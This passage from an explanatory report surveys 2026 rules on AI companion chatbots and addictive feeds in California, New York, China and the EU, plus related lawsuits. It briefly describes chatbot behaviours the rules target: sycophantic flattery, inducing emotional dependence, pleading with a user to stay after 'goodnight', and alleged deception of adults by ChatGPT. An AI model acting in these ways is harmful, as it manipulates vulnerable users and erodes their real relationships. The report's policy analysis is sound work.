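The law's timing also leaves a gap in protections for minors. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but most of its new duties start on 1 July. The part that deletes SB 243's protections for minors has no delayed start, so the law as written removes the three-hour reminder six months before the new limits replace it.

Independent audits come later still, by January 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which presumably covers most specialist companion apps. The exemption partly addresses an objection in a California State Assembly analysis of a related bill that the rules would cost startups too much. But it also supports a children's advocacy group's complaint, in the same analysis, that the bill protected children too little.

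### New York's twelve banned features

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed on 28 October, bans companies from offering minors 12 "unsafe" features. These include flattery and sycophancy, claims to have a personal relationship with the user, emotional appeals, and anything the chatbot presents as its own opinion.

New York's youth chatbot law doesn't define sycophancy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot curt with all teenagers.

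One ban that could backfire prohibits chatbots from using information about a minor's health or personal life that they learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would prevent a companion chatbot from accumulating the personal details that make it feel like an old friend. Read literally, it would also stop a chatbot from considering that a girl asking about painkillers had mentioned suicide the night before, or that a boy asking for a biscuit recipe is allergic to nuts. California's law avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety.

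### Which rules reach general-purpose assistants

Whether a rule covers ChatGPT matters more than whether it covers Character.ai, because far more people use ChatGPT. The definitions differ:

- **California** covers any chatbot that is capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. Eichen and Leong think this is likely to include some general-purpose chatbots.
- **New York's 2025 law** exempts systems that are "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*. A company could argue that its assistant fits this description, even if some users confide in it every night.
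- **New York's 2026 law** covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. A work or research tool offered to the public escapes only if it can't discuss anything else.
- **China** excludes question-answering services, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

One suspected cause of reduced contact is that people ask ChatGPT for things like recipes instead of calling their mothers. A ban on flattery or romance would not change this, even under the broadest definition.

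### China's rules apply to adults as well

China's rules come closest to addressing concerns about both validation and isolation. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships or design a service to replace social contact. Providers also may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other human-like services.

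To limit compulsive use, the rules require that when a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider remind them that the content comes from an AI and tell them how long they have been chatting after every two hours of continuous use. Providers must also let users leave at once, without prolonging the conversation. This would rule out a companion that responds to "goodnight" by pleading with the user to stay.

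Fines are at most about $15,000 for serious violations and $30,000 for those that harm someone's life or health, too little to trouble a large company. Authorities can also order a service to close, and app stores must check that a service has passed a safety assessment. These measures probably matter more than the fines.

Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that shortly before the rules began, ByteDance and Alibaba were moving to disable custom human-like characters in their assistants, Doubao and Qwen. The rules don't forbid such characters for adults, so the companies may have decided that the characters weren't worth the assessments and the risk. Some adults presumably lost a character they had talked to for months.

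### Addictive feeds and minimum ages

The European Union is using its Digital Services Act against features that make feeds hard to leave. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok in February, saying that infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode" by continually rewarding them with new content. A fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, or about $11 billion based on the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings false and promised to challenge them.

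In July the Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram over autoplay and infinite scroll, and Meta could be fined up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*. In November the Commission told TikTok to change what its feed recommends, according to Euronews (2026) in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*. The experiments on YouTube found little sign of a rabbit hole effect, but they tested political videos, and TikTok's feed gives viewers less choice over what they watch.

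Removing these features could save people a useful amount of time, but probably not most of the time they spend. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause about a third of social media use, and some of that use would continue without infinite scroll.

California's new social media law requires platforms to either stop offering "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or keep those users off the platform. Since December 2025, Australian law has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts.

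Some of the best evidence that age rules can change behaviour comes from China's gaming limits for minors. Barwick and colleagues found that the limits also reduced gaming among university students with underage friends. An age rule can therefore help people it doesn't cover by changing what their friends do. It may also spare a 14-year-old the choice between scrolling and missing out, because their classmates have to leave the platform too.

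### Lawsuits

Courts deal with harm that has already happened, but the threat of damages may change designs faster than a regulator can. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Unlike the bereaved families' suits against OpenAI and Character.ai, which each concern one person, this case concerns how a product treats the public. The states' case is about two months old, so a verdict is unlikely soon.

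Litigation over social media is further along. In March, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google. That is trivial for companies of their size, but thousands of similar claims are pending. A thousand such awards would total $6 billion, half the largest fine that Meta faces in Europe. Other juries may decide differently, and a verdict about one plaintiff is weak evidence about the average user.

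The chatbot lawsuits concern severe harm to vulnerable people, while the social media case was about design that keeps people scrolling. Neither kind of lawsuit works well for small effects spread over millions of users, because no individual could prove that a chatbot had made them 0.1 standard deviations lonelier.

### Objections to the rules

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told California's governor that the social media bill defined addictive features so broadly that it amounted to a ban for under-16s. It said the bill would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". Supporters reply that parents can't compete with the engineering behind a feed, and that a platform can keep its young users by dropping the features. The second point is more convincing for autoplay than for ranking, because a site with millions of posts has to put them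 in some order.

New York's chatbot law seems more vulnerable to the free-expression objection than a ban on infinite scroll, which applies whatever the posts are about. The chatbot law bans opinions and emotional appeals, so its application depends on what the chatbot says. The state can answer that it is protecting minors from a commercial product and that adults can still use the features banned for minors.

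To give adults that access, companies have to find out who is an adult, which puts everyone's privacy at risk. California will rely largely on phones and computers to pass on the age bracket their owner enters when setting up an account. For websites, Eichen and Leong report that the state's proposed regulations allow facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether someone is a minor. Typing in an age won't be enough. New York requires companies to delete the data immediately and to offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or keeps the user anonymous. These safeguards reduce the risk, but users have to trust companies to follow them.

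Isolated adults could lose support even under laws written for children. In New York, an adult who refuses an age check can get only the restricted version, which is not allowed to act like a friend. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot because they are ashamed to tell anyone else may be especially reluctant to scan their face first. An anonymous check would mostly solve this problem if people believed it was anonymous.

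### Testing the rules on users

New state laws in the US could provide some of the missing evidence. New York's restrictions start in January 2027 and California's in July, so for six months teenagers in New York will have restricted chatbots while most in California will not. Researchers could survey both groups about loneliness, time with friends and chatbot use before, during and after that period. They could also compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds in the same state, who differ little apart from how the law treats them.

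Companies could spoil the comparison by applying New York's rules nationwide, and teenagers could evade the age checks. The surveys would also need a question about whether teenagers had talked to anyone else when they were upset, because a fall in chatbot use would count as a success only if they had.
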